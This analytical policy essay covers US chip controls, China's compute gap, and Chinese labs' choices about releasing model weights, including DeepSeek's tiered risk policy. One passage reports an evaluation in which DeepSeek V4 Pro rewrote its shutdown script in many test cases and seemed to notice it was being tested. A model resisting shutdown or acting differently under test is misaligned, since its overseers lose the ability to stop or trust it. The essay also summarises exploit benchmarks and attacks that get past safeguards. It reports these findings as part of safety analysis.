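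Reinforcement learning also needs many chips, because the model generates its attempts at each task one token at a time. Agent tasks may take hours, and a lab with fewer chips must run fewer of them at once or wait longer. Generating these attempts depends heavily on fast memory, which Huawei lacks.

OpenAI uses about half of its compute to serve users, which also brings in the money for more chips. Parrack argues that the American chip advantage will matter more as AI improves, because the same chips can run AI systems that work as researchers, or as workers in companies and the military. At the end of 2025, OpenAI already had enough compute for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

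### Whether controls backfire

Many critics of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese labs better. Chan's examples include DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Z.ai has adopted, and Moonshot's linear attention. Controls also give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and those customers bring the revenue and software experience Huawei needs to catch up. On this view, the United States is giving up a large market and helping to create its own competitor.

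Efficient designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot help China only to a limited extent, because both companies publish them and American labs can use them too, on far more chips.

The argument that export controls push China to make its own chips is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what Huawei would have done without them, but two facts count against it for the next few years. First, Huawei's output is limited by memory and manufacturing tools, not by a lack of customers, so letting Nvidia back in would add to China's compute without freeing much that Huawei could have used. Second, Beijing has itself restricted Nvidia imports, which suggests that it would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures, but that the largest Chinese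 developers still mainly used Nvidia.

The objection is stronger for the 2030s. Huawei says it will make 1.4-nanometer chips by 2031 without EUV machines, using a technique called LogicFolding that stacks layers of circuits. TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4-nanometer chips in 2028, so success would cut Huawei's lag from about five years to three, going by Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Somala and Bye expect stacking to reach Huawei's AI chips only in 2030, two years after Nvidia's, and think Huawei will stay about four years behind until then. I put more weight on their forecast than on Huawei's because Huawei has not yet manufactured what it is promising, but neither is much help in predicting 2035.

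### Figures that would show the gap widening

China's share of the world's chips fell in 2024 and 2025, but this share leaves out smuggled and rented compute, so it doesn't show whether Chinese labs fell further behind. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall gap between American and Chinese labs had not changed much, but expected it to grow as American companies finished data centers with millions of chips. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

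The most useful figure would be China's share of the compute added each year, from all sources. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 would equal about 750,000 H100s if they were all Ascend 950s. To keep pace with the world market, Huawei would have to make the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s in 2027. If it makes fewer, and legal imports, smuggling and renting don't cover the difference, the gap will widen.

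Rented compute could change faster than any of the others, and outsiders know the least about it. Licence applications under the November rule should give the US government its first good count of the larger rental arrangements. If BIS published the total, analysts could replace the range of 670,000 to 9 million with a figure they could track. Until then, the best public signs will be Chinese developers' accounts, which show their spending on compute, and whether Moonshot's next major model takes six months or twelve.

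## Whether Chinese labs will go on releasing their best models

A shortage of chips gives Chinese labs a reason to release their weights, because other companies can then serve the customers the labs have to turn away. Three leading developers made different choices in autumn 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private. DeepSeek said it would keep releasing weights, but set conditions that become much stricter if its models catch up with the best American ones. Chinese labs as a group look unlikely to stop releasing weights in the next year. More likely, their very best models will come out late, with some abilities removed, or only as a paid service.

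### Alibaba and Zhipu

In spring 2026 Alibaba and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, released models that customers could use only through a service, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Zhipu's GLM-5-Turbo. But Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, and Alibaba published those of Qwen3.8-Max in August.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 without downloadable weights, returning to its usual practice for the Max line. Until August, it had kept all its Max models closed and released the weights of smaller ones. Qwen3.8-Max, released that month, was the first Max model with downloadable weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026), a post on PyTorch's Korean forum. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the November launch with earlier Qwen flagships, which makes the change look larger than it is.

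Alibaba promised open versions of smaller Qwen4 models in its launch post, and the first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came within three weeks. Its release is reported in a December 4 headline on the page of TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Its name suggests it has 35 billion weights, about 1.5% as many as Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private even though the model came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12, so a lead over every rival does not explain the decision. According to Stan, Alibaba removed data that would improve the model's attack skills and added safety training on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so fear of misuse is not a full explanation either.

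Money is a more likely reason. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max. If it released the weights, other hosts could sell the same model for less. Moonshot has less to lose because it can't serve all its customers. If this explanation is right, companies with plenty of chips will stop releasing their best models first. ByteDance, which has a huge chatbot business, already keeps its main models closed. American chip controls may therefore be prolonging open release by smaller Chinese labs.

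Some companies have instead become more open. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has released the weights of some flagship models. Baidu had fallen behind its rivals and needed users, much as Meta had when it promoted Llama.

A licence can also recover some of the lost revenue. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 puts commercial obligations on larger companies that sell access to the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Researchers can still download the weights, but the biggest hosts have to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

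### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). It published the weights 12 days after opening the paid service.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot's model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

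Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

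| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot's cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further on security material, which would probably restore some of what Moonshot removed.

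Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing an open model that could do more than any model already available, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example when they check old code that nobody has reviewed. The table suggests that the cuts made a difference by this relative standard, because they kept K3.1 Pro from beating DeepSeek's open model at hacking. But Moonshot designed and ran the test, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

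### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3. The policy restates the company's commitment to open weights, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open-weight release. It works as follows:

1. DeepSeek makes separate decisions about offering a model through its website and API (the connection that lets customers' software use the model) and about releasing the weights. Approval for one doesn't carry over to the other.
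2. It tests the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The last includes a model that copies or improves itself without permission.
3. Before releasing weights, it repeats the tests without the filters that run on its servers, because people who download the model don't get those filters.
4. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models that customers can use. The comparison puts the model in a tier.
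5. An ethics committee decides whether to release the weights of any model in the upper two tiers.
6. The model card must list the risks that DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing.

In the table, c is the new model's capability in one risk area, o is the best open-weight model's, and f is the best closed model's.

| Tier | Comparison | Requirements for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
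| L1 | c < o | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | o ≤ c < f | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a gradual release, and committee approval |
| L3 | c ≥ f | Committee approval, and a written record showing that the remaining risk is far enough below the red line |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. TechNode points out that DeepSeek sets the tier by risk area rather than overall ability, so a model that trails the frontier on most tests can still reach L3 in one area. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

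DeepSeek also considers how a model tends to behave. For example, it distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that is inclined to deceive them (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members. They come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Some of the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to give away will therefore also have an interest in selling it. But DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them.

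The policy has no numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it did so for safety or for money.

### What happens to a DeepSeek model that catches up

DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro would probably have been in L1. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open and closed models in every area tested. It compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. But Concordia also co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red-line categories, so it is not a complete outsider.

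That finding doesn't extend to V4.1-Flash, which scored far above Kimi K3 on Moonshot's hacking test. If no other open model was as good when DeepSeek released it, V4.1-Flash would have belonged in L2 for cyberattacks.

Kimi K3's hacking score is an example of an L2 result. NIST reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark that the US and British governments used in July. GLM-5.2, the best open model before it, scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The strongest American models scored well above both. Under DeepSeek's rules, K3 would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

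Suppose that in 2027 DeepSeek trains a model that matches the best public American model at hacking but trails it in the other three areas. One L3 result triggers the strictest rule. DeepSeek could still offer the model through its own service if the model passed that separate assessment, because the company can filter requests and close accounts. It would have three options for releasing the weights.

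The first is to show that the risk is acceptable without any filters. Concordia's results suggest this would be difficult. When testers adapted their attacks to get around V4 Pro's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance to such attacks by 18 to 47 points, but a downloaded copy doesn't have them. In tests of whether the model would accept being switched off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. These shutdown figures may be unreliable, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test.

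DeepSeek could also follow Moonshot and remove the dangerous ability. If that brought the model's hacking score below the American level, the model would drop to L2. It would still need the committee's approval, but not the written proof of a safety margin that L3 requires.

The third option is to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every month or two, and the DeepSeek model would fall from L3 to L2 once one of those models was clearly better at hacking. The L3 rule might therefore only delay a release by a couple of months.

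Waiting works only if American companies keep releasing stronger models. If they reserve their best ones for internal use, f stops rising and DeepSeek's model stays in L3. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January for safety reasons. A longer pause would help DeepSeek catch up with the public frontier, but its own rules would then make it harder to release the weights.

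The lower boundary moves too. Each time Moonshot or Zhipu releases a stronger model, o rises, and DeepSeek can release a more capable model in L1, where the policy requires no red-line analysis. If several companies followed the same rule, they could take turns releasing more dangerous models without any of them moving far ahead of the others. The policy therefore limits DeepSeek's lead over other developers more than it limits how dangerous open models become overall.

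The strictest rule will seldom apply for now, because Chinese models trail US models by roughly five or six months in general ability. It matters most if China catches up, which is also when DeepSeek would have the strongest commercial reason to stop releasing its best models.

### Beijing has not settled the question

The Chinese government could stop all of these releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that people read too much into one line when they take Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for open source as a promise not to do so. The first of Xi's four views on AI included openness, but the second called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to stay secure and controllable. He ended by urging better safeguards against loss of control.

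Chinese policy routinely pairs development with security. Xi said in 2014 that the two depend on each other, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving them equal weight. The phrase about open source appeared in China's 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing supports open models but hasn't decided how to balance them against security.

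One common theory is that officials will change their minds once open models help dissidents organise. Webster doubts this, because Chinese internet users must verify their identity, the authorities monitor the main platforms closely, and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, similarly told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as open models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United States might, that they are too dangerous to release.

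Events since August give mixed support to this idea. Webster pointed to tests in which Kimi K3 was well behind American models at hacking. Three months later, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's exploit tasks as K3 had, and Moonshot still published the weights. Officials apparently accepted the risk, or at least didn't act in time to stop the release. But the models are quickly getting better at hacking, which is the ability most likely to change officials' minds.

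The policies of DeepSeek and Moonshot may also reassure Beijing, which has less need to impose its own rules if companies are testing their models for danger and cutting back the models' hacking skills. If Beijing does act, it could require every lab to adopt DeepSeek's tiers.

### Washington wants American open models to win

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models and aimed to displace Chinese ones with American ones. It said the United States should have leading open models "founded on American values" and recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to compute, but left each developer to decide whether to release its weights. It also told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

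Other American proposals would restrict Chinese models directly. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other rival states. *Red Lines* (2026), a June report from a Washington think tank, called advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to US national security. It counted at least seven Chinese developers that had released formidable models as open weights.

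A ban on federal use would affect few of the people who download these models. The sanctions that the Treasury Secretary threatened in July over distillation could affect more of them, because American cloud companies would probably stop hosting a sanctioned lab's models. Chinese labs would then lose some of the foreign users who make open release worthwhile, which could push them towards keeping their models closed.

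Nathan Lambert thinks a wider ban would not work. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running it for large numbers of users. If the United States banned open models above some amount of training compute, he argues, another country would eventually train and release them, and Americans would use them with less oversight. The argument is persuasive for models a little behind the frontier but weaker at the frontier itself, where few companies can afford the training runs and governments could pressure each of them.

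### Who would gain or lose from a Chinese closure

If Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models, closed American labs would gain the customers who use Chinese models only because they can run them outside China. Price competition would continue for other customers, as Qwen4-Max's low prices show. American labs would also lose the ability to read about Chinese methods without publishing their own.

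If Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models, American open-weight developers such as Meta, Nvidia, Ai2 and Arcee would gain the most users. Lambert already expects the United States to start regaining ground in open-model adoption in early 2027, helped by Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron. These developers would gain less technically, because they also learn from Chinese reports and would lose strong models to distill from.

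If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models and methods, they would probably hurt each other most, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built on each other's published methods. The loss would be limited, since each lab also invents methods and learns from the rest of the world, but labs short of chips have the least computing power to spare for repeating each other's experiments. Closing would probably widen the American lead slightly, even if it made individual Chinese companies richer.

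Qwen4-Max shows how such borrowing becomes harder to trace. Alibaba disclosed a good deal about the design, including the number of weights and a table that the second layer uses to look up short runs of tokens. 박 notes that the table resembles Engram, a method DeepSeek had published, but Alibaba neither cited DeepSeek nor gave the equations. Alibaba's graph shows training progress from 0 to 100% instead of the number of tokens, much as OpenAI hid the compute in its graph for GPT-4. DeepSeek can no longer inspect Alibaba's best model directly, although Alibaba can still read DeepSeek's papers.

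Outside researchers would lose access more gradually. They could go on studying K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month. Researchers use weights to examine what happens inside a model, to test it without a company's filters and to repeat an experiment years later. A paid service allows little of this. The US government would have the same problem. CAISI has been able to run Chinese models on its own servers, but for new models it would have to rely on services that Chinese companies control.

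### The releases to watch

| Next event | Forecast it would test | Evidence for the forecast | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's next major model | DeepSeek will keep releasing its best weights | The weights appear soon after the paid service, with the promised statement in the model card | The model stays service-only for several months |
| Moonshot's successor to K3 | Labs will remove dangerous abilities and then release | Moonshot publishes the weights and another comparison with and without the cuts | Moonshot keeps the model closed, or releases it with no cuts |
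| Zhipu's GLM-5.5, possibly in early 2027 | Commercial pressure will close smaller labs too | Zhipu sells access but withholds the weights | Zhipu releases the weights, as it did with GLM-5.2 |
| Larger Qwen4 models | Alibaba will open only models well below its best | The open versions stay small | Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max or a model close to it |
| The next large jump in open models' hacking ability | Beijing will step in over cyber risk | Officials require approval before a lab publishes weights | The weights come out as usual |

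Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is the best test of the commercial explanation, because Zhipu has no cloud business on Alibaba's scale. If Zhipu keeps the weights private, the pressure to close models has spread beyond the companies with the most chips. Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight labs would run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that this would show in their models three to nine months later. DeepSeek doesn't fit the forecast so far. According to a November headline from Yicai, which published 刘's article, 31 investors have surfaced in a DeepSeek funding round and Liang Wenfeng remains in control. New investors may eventually want more revenue from the company's best models, but Liang can still decide to release the weights.
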